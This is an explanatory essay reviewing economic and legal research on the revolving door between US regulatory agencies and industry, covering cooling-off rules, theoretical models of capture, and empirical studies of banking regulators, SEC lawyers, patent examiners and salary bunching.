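# The revolving door and regulatory capture: what the empirical studies show

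## What the revolving door is and why its effect is hard to measure

The revolving door is the movement of people between government offices and the companies, law firms or lobbying firms with a stake in those offices' decisions. An outbound move takes someone from government to industry. Scott Gottlieb, for example, ran the US Food and Drug Administration and joined the board of the drug company Pfizer 83 days after leaving. An inbound move goes the other way. Mary Jo White spent a decade defending Wall Street banks and executives at a law firm before becoming chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of senior federal regulators from college graduation onwards and found that those who move between the sectors typically do so several times.

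The usual fear is that the revolving door leads to regulatory capture. Following Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, this means regulation steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. *In Defense of the Revolving Door* (Wang, 2026) notes that calling an agency captured is a moral judgment, because it implies that the industry's wishes were an illegitimate basis for policy.

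Capture could happen at several points in a career. A newcomer from industry may arrive already sharing its outlook. An official who hopes to leave may do favours for possible employers, and a former official may press old colleagues on a new employer's behalf. American law deals mainly with what people do after they leave. Federal officials who worked personally and substantially on a matter may not later contact the government about it for someone else, and a two-year bar covers matters to which they had a looser connection. Congress has added cooling-off periods, during which former officials may not take certain jobs or contact their old agency. These last one year for senior executive-branch staff and two for the most senior, such as vice presidents. On the whole these rules restrict contact with the government more than they restrict jobs, though the Federal Reserve, the US central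 bank, does limit direct moves by its senior examiners to related banks.

A separate statute bars people still in office from working on a matter in which they have a financial interest, unless they disclose the interest and get a written waiver. This includes matters involving a firm with which they are negotiating a job, but an official who only hopes for an offer has nothing to disclose.

### How many people make the move

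*Leave the Door Open?*, a 2026 article by Eckstein, Granov and Shillo in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, examined the work histories of 6,430 directors and executive officers at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American public firms. Only 495 of them, or 7.7%, had worked in government, but 298 of the 500 companies had at least one such person.

Only 128 of the 495 people joined a company in the sector that their old office covered, so the total is not a count of regulators who went to work for the firms they regulated. The largest group, 83 people, came from the military. Another 65 came from the Federal Reserve, many of them from the boards of its regional banks, and the total also includes ambassadors and officials of foreign governments. But the count leaves out moves to law firms and lobbying firms, where many former officials go.

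Eckstein and colleagues use these data to argue that the revolving door has no single effect, and that what it does depends, among other things, on which agency a person comes from. The numbers certainly vary. The SEC supplied 13 people, the Federal Trade Commission two, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration one each. The average gap between a person's last government post and their current company post was 2.8 years for former members of Congress and 11.4 years for people from the SEC. (The gap runs to the *current* post, so someone who left the SEC for a law firm and joined a corporate board ten years later counts as having waited ten years.)

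But head counts and gaps cannot show what anyone did while in office, and the paper acknowledges that the number of movers may not track the harm. To support its claim that the effect varies by agency, it relies on earlier studies. Those of the patent office point to capture, those of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission point against it, and those of the SEC disagree. This support is weaker than it looks because the studies also differ in their methods, and differences between agencies cannot explain the split over the SEC. The claim is still plausible, because what an official can offer a future employer does vary by agency.

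### What the prospect of a job might do

Researchers have proposed several accounts of why firms hire former officials. Each implies something different about how officials behave beforehand.

| Hypothesis | Why firms hire former officials | What officials do while still in office |
|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | To reward past leniency | Go easy on firms that may later hire them |
| Connections | For the people they know in government | Cultivate contacts at the expense of enforcement |
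| Human capital | For their skill | Enforce hard, to build skill and to show it |
| Regulatory schooling (a version of human capital) | For their knowledge of complex rules | Learn the rules in order to sell that knowledge later, and perhaps favour complexity |

The labels vary from paper to paper. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) contrasts "quid pro quo" with "regulatory schooling". *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) contrasts "human capital" with "rent seeking", which includes both currying favour and networking. It helps to separate those two because they should affect enforcement differently. An official who wants a job at one firm has a reason to spare that firm, while an official who is busy making contacts may neglect enforcement in general.

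The more optimistic half of the table comes from two economic models published in the same issue of the *RAND Journal of Economics*. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che 1995) considers an official who can use their time in government to build technical expertise or connections. If the industry wants to hire for expertise, the work an official does to become attractive to it can also make them a better regulator. The official also has a reason to regulate more aggressively, as a signal of ability, because prospective employers cannot observe that ability directly. For example, an SEC lawyer who hopes to defend companies against the agency later can demonstrate their skill by beating such companies in court.

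Che also shows that even collusion can help the government. An official must find something out about the firm to have anything to trade, so the hope of a profitable side deal is a reason to monitor the firm more closely. Such deals sometimes fall through, and then the government benefits from the extra monitoring. The "optimal tolerance" in Che's title can therefore be above zero.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, reaches a similarly favorable view by considering investment in public utilities. An electricity company that builds a power station has to trust the regulator not to force its prices down once the money is spent. If the company's managers and the regulator serve fixed terms that end together, neither side has much reason to cooperate near the end, and because both know this, they have less reason to cooperate earlier. Salant finds that incentives to invest are then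 minimal. Staggered terms and a revolving door can restore those incentives, provided that each side's conduct depends on what happened before. A regulator who expects to work at the company later has a stake in its future, and so has a reason not to harm it for short-term gain.

Neither model rules out the possibility that a job after office works as a bribe. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a well-paid job of this kind as an implicit bribe, which firms can use in societies where open bribes are too risky. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, ask why a firm might prefer to offer the job even when it could pay a bribe in secret.

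In their model, a firm wants to launch a product that is worth *G* to it. With probability *q* the product is unsafe and does damage *D* to other people, where *D* > *G* > *qD*. For example, if the gain is 10, the damage is 30 and the chance of harm is one in five, the expected damage is 6, so a policymaker who knows nothing more should approve the product. A policymaker who learns that it is unsafe should refuse, because 30 is more than 10. The decision therefore depends on an expert at the agency who looks for evidence of danger. The expert cannot invent evidence but can sometimes hide it, and the policymaker approves the product when the expert reports nothing.

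The firm would willingly reward an expert for silence, but no court will enforce such a promise, so the expert can't be sure the firm will keep it. Each expert serves briefly, while the firm deals with the agency indefinitely. When the firm hires an expert who kept quiet, later experts can see that silence was rewarded. If the firm broke its promise, it would lose the favours those experts could have done for it, so a firm that cares enough about the future keeps its word. A secret payment builds no such reputation, and a publicised one invites an investigation that might reverse the decision. Somebody also has to propose a bribe, which exposes the firm to whistleblowers. The prospect of a job can work without anyone mentioning it, because experts can see where their predecessors ended up. If asked, the firm can also say that it hired a skilled person, which may well be true.

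De Chiara and Schwarz generally favour a conditional ban rather than a complete one. Under a conditional ban, an expert who reported nothing against a firm may not join it. A complete ban would stop useful expertise from reaching firms, and agencies would have to pay more to people who now accept a lower salary because they expect a good job afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz also think the length of a cooling-off period should depend on what the official reported, and they doubt that one length suits every agency. But if a firm can affect how safe its product is and is keen to hire from the agency, a conditional ban gives it a reason to underinvest in safety, so that the experts have more to report.

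All of these arguments take the industry's needs as given. *The revolving door* (Zheng, 2015) pointed out that officials can also increase those needs. A lawyer who will one day sell advice on a regulation does better if the regulation covers more companies and is harder to follow. Zheng calls this the market-expansion incentive. In enforcement, officials responding to it would bring more cases, claim wider jurisdiction and seek higher penalties. In rulemaking, they would seek broader powers and write complicated rules, with flexible standards instead of bright lines. The idea is close to the regulatory schooling hypothesis, except that Zheng's officials deliberately create demand for their expertise and do not just profit from what they have learned. Zheng offers it as a possibility for others to test and does not argue that it is the main motive anywhere. If officials do respond to this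 incentive, though, being tough on industry does not necessarily mean they are serving the public.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, an expert who found nothing and an expert who hid the evidence submit the same blank report. Researchers who study real agencies face a similar difficulty. Occasionally there is proof of a deal. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, went to prison for nine months for approving a Boeing contract at inflated prices to improve her chances of a job there. But when an official and a company have only an unspoken understanding, prosecutors and economists have no such proof to find.

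Regulators also tend to show leniency by not acting. The SEC does not release data on the people it investigated and then chose not to charge, so outsiders see only the cases that went ahead. Even those can be hard to interpret. deHaan and colleagues report that 93% of the SEC cases they studied ended in settlement. They did not use settlement as a measure of toughness because either the defendant or the agency may have given in.

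Leaving out the cases that officials never bring can badly distort a comparison. In a hypothetical example, two officials each receive ten similar files, five strong and five weak. Official A brings all ten cases and collects $1 million from each strong one and $0.4 million from each weak one, for a total of $7 million and an average of $0.7 million. Official B drops the five weak cases and collects $5 million, an average of $1 million. A study that compares average penalties will rank B as tougher, although B let five offenders off and collected $2 million less. If B then leaves for a law firm, the study will find that officials who go through the revolving door enforce the law more strictly.

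Comparing totals would fix this case, but it would make an official look tougher just for receiving more files. Even a full list of the dropped cases would not show why B dropped them. B may have wanted to please a future employer, or may have judged that the staff time was better spent on something else.

This is an instance of the selection problem, the error that arises when the people or cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they can't. It also affects comparisons between officials who leave and those who stay. Able officials probably get both better results and more outside offers. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated banking regulators stay in their jobs for less time. So leavers may have stronger records than stayers even if the prospect of a future job never changed anyone's behaviour.

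Another problem with comparing leavers and stayers is that the hope of a job can influence everyone who might leave, including officials who sought an offer and never got one. Those officials stay, so the study counts them as unaffected by the revolving door. If the hope of a job made everyone in the office equally lenient, the comparison would show no difference.

Even if a researcher overcame these problems and showed that the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient, that would not prove capture, because a lighter rule is not always a worse one. Salant's regulator may look soft for going easy on the electricity company, but customers gain if the power station gets built. Wang discusses a harder case, from the legal scholar Shalini Bhargava Ray's work on US immigration agencies. Employers there often want easier access to foreign workers, and it is far from obvious that this conflicts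 with the public interest. Ray observes that front-line enforcement officers, unlike the agencies' lawyers and managers, have few outside careers that would teach them about the interests of the people they deport. Ray considers this a fault, and proposes teaching the officers more transferable skills and finding them career openings, including some in the private sector, so that they are restrained in much the way the revolving door restrains their superiors.

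## Evidence that job prospects make regulators tougher

Most of the evidence that job prospects make officials tougher comes from US banking regulators and the SEC. The banking studies compare agencies' strictness with how many of their staff leave. The main SEC study is more detailed, because court records link individual lawyers to their cases.

### Banking regulators

Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a US banking regulator. These regulators included the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, two other federal agencies and the state banking departments. For each year from 1988 to 2013, the researchers used the CVs to classify each person as working in the private sector, working at a regulator, in education or out of work. They counted a switch from a private job one year to a job at a regulator the next as a move in,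 and the reverse as a move out. When two jobs overlapped, the researchers used the years before and after to determine the direction of the move.

To measure strictness, they counted the most severe orders each federal agency issued in each state and year. These were cease-and-desist orders, which can stop a bank from growing or force it to sell assets; "prompt corrective action" directives, which restrict a bank according to how much capital it has; and decisions to suspend or end a bank's deposit insurance. They left out fines and bans, which agencies generally impose on individuals, and written agreements that federal courts cannot enforce.

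If banks reward leniency with jobs, few officials should leave when enforcement is intense, because few will have earned the reward. The regulatory schooling hypothesis instead predicts that more people will join regulatory agencies at such times to learn the rules, and that more officials will leave because their knowledge has become more valuable.

Lucca and colleagues found that moves into and out of regulatory jobs both rise with enforcement. About seven extra enforcement orders in a state and year (one standard deviation) are associated with a rise in the yearly rate of moves in from about 5.5% to 7.1%, and in the rate of moves out from about 3.5% to 3.8%. The coefficients are 0.245 and 0.04 per hundred orders, respectively. The increase in moves out is small, but it persists when the researchers compare different states in the same year.

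The slight rise in exits during crackdowns is also stronger evidence than its size suggests. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators are less likely to leave when local banks have more bad loans or are failing. Enforcement is likely to be heaviest at those times, so exits should fall during crackdowns even if every official is honest. The rise therefore counts against the simplest version of the quid pro quo hypothesis.

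But the test has a serious weakness because it never links an official to a bank. If an examiner spared one bank during a crackdown on all the others and then took a job there, that would be a clear quid pro quo. Yet it would appear in these data as one more exit in a year of intense enforcement, and so would count *against* the quid pro quo hypothesis. The exits also include moves to private employers other than banks.

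The exit rate is also flawed because it is a share of everyone in the sample, including people who were not working for a regulator at the time. An agency that has recently hired many people has more staff who could leave, so its exits may rise even if each person is no more likely to go.

The sample may also not represent bank supervisors well. Of the 35,604 profiles that Lucca and colleagues found before removing duplicates, 21,396 came from the Federal Reserve. They selected people by employer, describe no step that would remove Fed economists, payments staff or others who never supervised a bank, and don't report results for supervisors alone. If the other employees' moves are unrelated to enforcement, they only add noise, but it is hard to know whether that is so without separate figures. The CVs are also self-posted, and younger people and those still working are more likely to post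 one.

The evidence for regulatory schooling is weaker than the evidence against quid pro quo. The schooling hypothesis is about complex rules, and a count of orders does not measure complexity. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve". In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, they warn against treating it as conclusive.

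They are more confident that regulators have trouble keeping staff. Based on a straight line fitted to all the years' entrants, they estimate that about 88% of people who joined in 1988 stayed for three years or more, against 64% of those who joined in 2008. People with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others, a large difference given the median stay of six years. The researchers argue from this that tighter restrictions on later jobs could make it harder to attract and keep good people. Part of the decline may not be real, however, because someone who spent a year at a regulator in the late 1980s may well have left it off a CV posted decades later. Such omissions would make early recruits seem to have stayed longer than they did.

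### Stricter states and employable examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators*, a companion paper by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), has a much better measure of strictness. It studies banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting, on a schedule of 12 or 18 months fixed by law. Because the schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, a consistent difference between the two sets of ratings must come from the examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. The gap varied by state, which gave the researchers a measure of how lenient each state was.

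Lucca and colleagues used online CVs to calculate the proportion of each state's examiners who later found jobs in finance. The proportion was lower in the more lenient states. They cite this as evidence that harsher state supervisors leave more often, which is roughly the opposite of what would happen if financial firms rewarded leniency with jobs.

However, the comparison is between states, so it does not show that the harsher examiners within a state were the ones who got the jobs. The careful design behind the ratings does not help with this comparison, because examiners' employability is not randomly assigned across states.

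Agarwal and colleagues mostly interpret the result as reflecting the quality of examiners. They use the share of examiners who move into finance both as a sign of how good a state's examiners are and to test whether the revolving door causes leniency. So the prospect of a job in finance may have made examiners stricter, or good examiners may have been both stricter and easier to employ.

A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap between federal and state ratings by around 50%, about twice the effect of a similar change in the share moving into finance. State examiners seem to go easier on banks when the local economy is weak, whatever their own career plans. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to regulatory capture, but in the 2013 version they reported no support for explanations based on corruption, among which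 they included the revolving door.

### SEC lawyers in court

deHaan and colleagues could follow individuals. They took 284 civil cases over false accounting that the SEC brought between 1990 and 2007, found the names of 336 SEC lawyers in the court dockets, and traced where those lawyers went next. By 2011, 196 were still at the SEC and 37 had left for employers other than law firms. The rest, about 31%, had joined law firms.

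The researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Criminal proceedings require a referral to the Department of Justice and a higher standard of proof. A chief executive who faces charges is likely to fight harder than a company would, and may have influential friends whom an ambitious lawyer would not want to offend.

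They also estimated how valuable SEC experience would be to each lawyer's next employer by counting how often that law firm had defended a client in the same set of cases. Latham & Watkins had done so six times, for example, so a lawyer who went there scored six. Lawyers who stayed at the SEC or joined a firm that had defended no one in those cases scored zero. If job prospects make lawyers tougher or more lenient, the effect should be strongest among those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC.

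Leaving for a law firm made little difference in itself. These lawyers collected more in cases where there were any damages, but were no more likely than their colleagues to seek damages, bring in criminal prosecutors or charge the chief executive. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined specialist firms:

| Outcome | How common it was | Change with one more unit of SEC specialisation |
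|---|---|---|
| Damages | Present in about 75% of observations | 28% higher, where there were any |
| Criminal proceedings | 45% | 6.8% more likely |
| Charges against the chief executive | 54% | 7.4% more likely |

One unit is the difference between joining a firm that appeared once in these cases and joining one that appeared twice. The pattern is what one would expect if, as in Che's model, lawyers enforce hard to show future employers what they can do. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's director of enforcement, gave a similar explanation to the *New York Times*. According to Wyatt (2012), in *Study Questions Risk of S.E.C. Revolving Door*, Khuzami argued that companies hiring a former regulator want someone with credibility inside the agency, which a lawyer who had cut corners would lack. (Khuzami did, of course, have an interest in saying so.)

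Some of the other tests are also consistent with the idea that job prospects make regulators tougher. None of the lawyers joined a firm they had faced in one of these cases. Those who went on to specialist firms were more likely to bring criminal proceedings against local companies, even though local companies' law firms were the obvious places to look for work.

The estimates are fairly fragile, though. The result for chief executives is significant only at the 10% level. The result for damages loses significance if the researchers rank the new employers by prestige instead of counting their SEC cases.

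These percentages come from the 2014 manuscript. The published article, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), uses the same number of lawyers and cases and reaches the same overall conclusion, with two exceptions. There was some evidence of weaker enforcement when the SEC's lawyers worked in Washington, where they have more access to senior officials, and when the firms defending a case employed more former SEC lawyers. In the manuscript, the first exception appears only in criminal proceedings, for Washington lawyers who went to specialist firms, and the second appears only in damages.

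The second exception comes from a test involving the firms that SEC lawyers face in court, although the manuscript's introduction describes it as a finding about the firms they *join*. The result suggests that former officials can help their clients after leaving the SEC, which is compatible with the idea that job prospects make lawyers tougher. The finding also emerged late, since Wyatt reported in 2012 that the researchers had found no sign of leniency towards firms with many SEC alumni.

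### Ability, effort and the cases nobody sees

Ability could also explain these results, since specialist firms may simply hire the best lawyers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for whether each lawyer had attended an elite law school and how many SEC cases they had worked on. Adjusting for each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving the SEC did not change the results. They add that if ability fully explained the results, everyone who left for a good job should have a tough record, not only those who went to specialist firms.

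This probably doesn't settle the question. Firms that regularly fight the SEC can best judge its lawyers, so they may spot talent that a law degree and a case count don't show. Lawyers who later joined law firms had also worked on cases against smaller companies, which were more likely to be delisted and whose share prices had fallen further when the misconduct came to light. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but a lawyer who happened to get a shocking case could still have both a tough record and a good job offer.

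deHaan and colleagues also argue that the distinction need not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tougher enforcement from these lawyers either way. But it would matter for a ban on such moves. If the hope of a job makes lawyers work harder, a ban would weaken the efforts of those already at the agency. If they are simply able, a ban might keep them there for longer, although it might also put off the next recruits.

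The cases the SEC never brought are a bigger problem. A lawyer can look tough in court because the lenient decisions were made earlier, as in the invented example of the official who drops weak cases. Most of the lawyers in this sample probably belonged to the SEC's trial unit, which takes over after the agency decides to bring charges, so the study largely leaves out the investigators who could have quietly let a company off.

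The researchers tested for leniency indirectly by looking at the quarter of cases with the most press coverage. The SEC would find it hard to drop such cases, so a lawyer who wanted to please future employers would have to seek lighter charges or penalties. The researchers found no sign of this. That is mildly reassuring about famous scandals, but little-known cases are the most at risk of lenient treatment.

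The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has concentrated on this earlier stage. Its investigator Michael Smallberg told Wyatt that POGO did not dispute the findings, but had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any litigation. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes former SEC employees helping companies influence new rules, counter investigations, block shareholder proposals and win exemptions from the law, little of which would appear in court records.

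POGO's *Revolving Regulators* also cites cases of apparent harm, in which the SEC's own inspector general thought the revolving door had helped to stave off enforcement. They include cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme. Wyatt reports that Spencer Barasch, a former SEC investigator, worked for Stanford Financial after investigating it at the agency. In 2012 the SEC barred him for a year from representing clients before it. These cases show that averages can hide serious failures, but not how common such failures are.

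Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, considers how the study measures job incentives and oversight, and concludes that "its limitations are too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". The measure of incentives is a weak point, because it misses lawyers who hoped for a job at a specialist firm and never got one. Still, Hayes's verdict seems a little harsh, because if lawyers heading for specialist firms had routinely been lenient with defendants in court, the results should have tended in the opposite direction, unless the lawyers' greater ability hid their leniency.

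### Senior officials

Trial lawyers may be the wrong people to study. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) argue that several layers of review limit what the SEC's ordinary staff can do for a future employer, and that the greater danger lies with the directors who set the agency's agenda. deHaan and colleagues do not study senior leaders. The argument also makes their positive result harder to interpret. If superiors check a lawyer's work closely enough to prevent favours, they probably deserve some of the credit for the tough outcomes too, as do the other lawyers on the case (the average was 2.35 lawyers per case). deHaan and colleagues assume that trial lawyers have some influence, and point out that if they had none, there would be no reason to worry about their job prospects.

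Duchin and Wang studied 1,338 top federal regulators and found that those with revolving-door careers issued more regulation, but not more deregulation, and enforced the rules more strictly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that senior officials who move between government and industry generally do what industry wants. But these officials often move back and forth several times, so the effect of jobs they hoped to get is difficult to separate from the effect of jobs they had already held. They may also have differed from other regulators to begin with, since they came from relatively poor backgrounds and worked for stronger firms.

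Duchin and Wang also found that these officials' regulations were more complex, as the regulatory schooling hypothesis predicts. The finding also fits Zheng's suggestion that officials may create demand for their own expertise. The areas these officials regulated may have needed complex rules, but if they did not, some of the apparent toughness harmed the public.

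## Evidence that job prospects and past employers make regulators lenient

Some of the earliest tests looked at commissioners' votes at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. William Gormley (1979) asked whether commissioners who had come from broadcasting voted differently from their colleagues. Jeffrey Cohen (1986) also looked at where commissioners went next, and found that those who later joined the industry voted more in its favour in their last year. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, cite both studies as showing no pro-industry bias at the FCC. That may be fair for commissioners' time in office as a whole, but the quid pro quo hypothesis would predict a shift in the last year, when an official has most reason to please a future employer. But the FCC has only a few commissioners at a time, so a handful of people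 could produce such a pattern by chance.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

Much stronger evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and then linked those examiners to the firms they later joined. (The figures below come from their July 2024 revision.)

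Nearly all of these firms are law firms, which most inventors hire to write their applications and argue with the patent office. Examiners know which law firm is involved because its name is on the cover sheet of every letter. For example, the cover sheet for an early rejection of Google's application to patent its PageRank search algorithm names the law firm Harrity & Snyder but not Google. In 2024, an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000.

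The patent office sorts applications by technology and sends each one to an "art unit", a group of examiners with a very narrow subject, such as the mechanical parts of disk drives. Applications are assigned almost at random within the unit, so examiners can't pick out easy ones from a law firm they would like to join. But they have a lot of freedom in how they handle the applications they get. Supervisors must approve their decisions but tend not to scrutinize them much, because they have their own cases and an incentive to keep output high. Examiners usually begin by rejecting some of the claims, the statements that define what the patent would cover. The applicant then narrows the claims until the examiner accepts them or the applicant gives up. About 63% of the applications ended in a patent.

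Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how the same examiner treated different firms, adjusting for how each firm fares with other examiners. Suppose an examiner grants 70% of the applications from a firm that later hires them and 60% of those from other firms. If other examiners also approve that firm's applications 2 percentage points more often than average, the unexplained gap is 8 points. The gap can't then be explained by some examiners being generous to everyone or some firms filing better applications.

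Depending on the comparison, patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6–17.6%) higher for firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate comes from the most demanding comparison, which adjusts for both the examiner and the firm.

Examiners might grant more patents to their future employers for reasons other than favouritism. For example, a lawyer who writes clear applications in an examiner's specialty might win more patents from that examiner, who might then want to work with the lawyer. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that an examiner could have joined but didn't, since an examiner who hopes to work in a particular area has reason to be lenient toward several firms there. Excluding the actual employer, they found that examiners' grant rates were 5.0 percentage points higher for firms in the same ZIP code as that employer and 2.3 points higher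 for firms elsewhere in the same city.

The favouritism was also greater when the job market was strong. It averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in years of weak growth. A good match between examiner and firm can't easily explain this difference, because it should matter just as much in a recession.

In another test, examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference. The test is clever because the examiners chose their universities before they handled any applications. But Tabakovic and Wollmann report 952,162 applications for the examiners who left, although those examiners handled only about 7% of the million applications in the main data. Unless this discrepancy is explained, the result deserves less weight.

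### Whether the extra patents were deserved

Tabakovic and Wollmann measured patent quality by counting how often later patents cited each one. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests that better inventions don't explain why the examiners favoured those firms.

That gap is too large for leniency alone to explain. If an examiner grants 17.6% more patents than they should, the extra ones make up 15% of the total (17.6 out of 117.6). Even if nobody ever cited them, they would lower the average citation count by only 15%. The rest of the gap could be chance, since the estimate has a wide margin of error. Otherwise, the applications may have been weaker from the start, which would make the high grant rate even more suspicious, or they may have come from fields where citations are rarer, which would make citations a weaker measure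 of quality.

The wording of the patents also suggests leniency. Strict examiners make applicants add qualifying language, which narrows what a patent covers. Examination added about 65 words on average to the shortest independent claim, but 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the firm later hired the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasize this result less because the data on claims contain errors they could not correct.

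Together, these tests are good evidence that examiners favour firms they might join. They don't show explicit deals, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, and an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone they will soon ask for a job. They also don't show that the office would do better without the revolving door. In general, patents from examiners who later left received roughly 6–9% more citations, so these people may have been better examiners except when a future employer was involved.

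Patent examiners may behave differently from deHaan and colleagues' SEC lawyers because the two groups can offer future employers different things. An examiner makes decisions largely alone and can help a law firm directly by granting its clients' patents, whereas an SEC lawyer usually shares a case with colleagues and can impress future employers by winning it.

### Officials who keep their salaries down

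Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied how outside jobs influence officials who are still in government. They used the pay threshold for the one-year cooling-off period, which applies to senior staff. For most officials, "senior" means having basic pay of at least 86.5% of a particular grade on the federal executive pay scale, which came to $172,400 in 2021. Bonuses and local pay supplements do not count. An official just below this threshold can contact their old agency on a new employer's behalf soon after leaving, unless another restriction applies.

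Their data consist of about 22 million yearly payroll records from 2004 to 2021. They describe these as 22 million employees, but each person has a new record every year, and they could follow about 2.85 million individuals by name. The estimates below come from the October 2023 draft, the latest available, except where an earlier draft is named. Xiao lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*.

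If officials want to avoid the restriction, some will probably turn down raises or promotions that would take them over the salary threshold. Salaries would then bunch just below it. To measure this bunching, Kalmenovitz and colleagues counted the employees in each $1,000 pay band at each agency. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the threshold, and used it to estimate how many people would have been in those bands without the restriction. They also adjusted for the tendency of many federal workers to cluster at the top of their pay grade anyway.

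Each person missing from above the threshold should appear in the excess below it, so the researchers extended the gap upwards until the number of missing people matched the excess. The top of the gap shows how much pay the most willing official gave up. The share of people missing from the gap shows how common the behaviour was. If the curve predicts 100 people there and only 51 are present, 49% responded to the restriction.

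In a simplified version of their model, the proportion of pay an official will give up is

Δw/w = λθτ / (r − μ).

Here *w* is the threshold salary, Δ*w* is the pay forgone, λ is the rate at which outside offers arrive, θ is the appeal of an outside job relative to a government one, and τ is the fraction of the outside wage lost to the restriction. Dividing by *r* − μ, the discount rate minus wage growth, converts the yearly loss into a lifetime loss. If nobody offers outside jobs or nobody wants them, there should be no bunching.

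Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant bunching in 33 of the 166 agencies in their sample, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. On average, 49% of officials who would otherwise have earned just over the threshold kept their pay below it, giving up $6,400 a year. They put this loss at 7.4% of average pay, but that average seems to be for the whole federal workforce. For someone at the 2021 threshold, $6,400 was 3.7% of pay.

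The estimates also changed a lot between drafts. In March 2023, Kalmenovitz and colleagues reported bunching in 13 agencies, with 32% of people responding to the threshold, based on a narrower range of salaries around it. The evidence that bunching exists is therefore stronger than the evidence of how widespread it is.

The SEC provides a good check because it was exempt from the restriction until 2013. If its staff clustered below the threshold for some other reason, such as a quirk of the pay scale, the clustering should have appeared before the exemption ended. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant clustering at the SEC only afterwards. They also searched federal law for other rules that use the 86.5% figure and found only a measure of engine efficiency.

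The people involved had earned more promotions and bonuses than others earlier on, which suggests their careers had not stalled. They took fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. They were then more likely to leave government and, if they left, more likely to go into lobbying.

Congressional staff also appear to respond to the prospect of lobbying jobs. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* studied full-time staffers from 2001 to 2016. Those earning at least 75% of a member's salary were banned from lobbying former colleagues for one year, but enforcement was weak until the 2007 Honest Leadership and Open Government Act strengthened it. Staffers' salaries then began to cluster below the threshold, which has been $130,500 since 2009. The clustering was stronger among committee and Senate staff, whose contacts are especially valuable to lobbying firms. One senior staffer told Wirsching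 about a colleague who had asked their employer not to give them a raise because it would trigger the ban.

Wirsching also found that moving below the threshold raised a staffer's chance of becoming a lobbyist straight after leaving by about two percentage points, from an average of 1.5% a year. Those who became lobbyists this way brought in more revenue in their first year of lobbying than former staffers subject to the ban. Some of this may reflect planning, since staffers who have already decided to lobby have the most reason to turn down a raise.

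### From wanting a job to going easy on industry

Bunching is good evidence that officials value outside jobs, but it does not show what they do to get those jobs. An official who hopes to impress employers by being tough has as much reason to avoid the ban as one who hopes to please them by being lenient. Wirsching cites research suggesting that the prospect of a lobbying career makes congressional staff more productive.

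To test for leniency, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared agencies with and without significant bunching. A typical agency with bunching imposed 8.9 fewer rules. Its rules also generated 9.5 million fewer forms and took up 2.1 million fewer hours of paperwork a month.

This comparison is weak because the agencies differ in many other ways. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, where salaries also cluster below the threshold, compiles economic statistics. The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board, another agency on the list, runs a savings plan for federal workers. Both would have few rules for industry even without capture. In their March draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues adjusted for differences such as an agency's powers, but acknowledged that whatever leads officials to cluster below the threshold could itself reduce the regulatory burden. A lighter burden also isn't always worse.

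The second test also uses the SEC, where the restriction made outside jobs less valuable only for lawyers who earned more than the threshold. If the hope of such jobs had been making lawyers lenient, these lawyers should have become stricter once the restriction took effect. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that the higher-paid lawyers' enforcement activity did increase relative to that of the lower-paid lawyers.

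This evidence is much more persuasive because it compares lawyers at one agency before and after a change in the law. Its main weakness is that the change also gave lawyers who wanted outside jobs a reason to keep their pay below the threshold. Those who stayed above it may have already cared more about enforcement, in which case some of the increase would reflect who was in the group.

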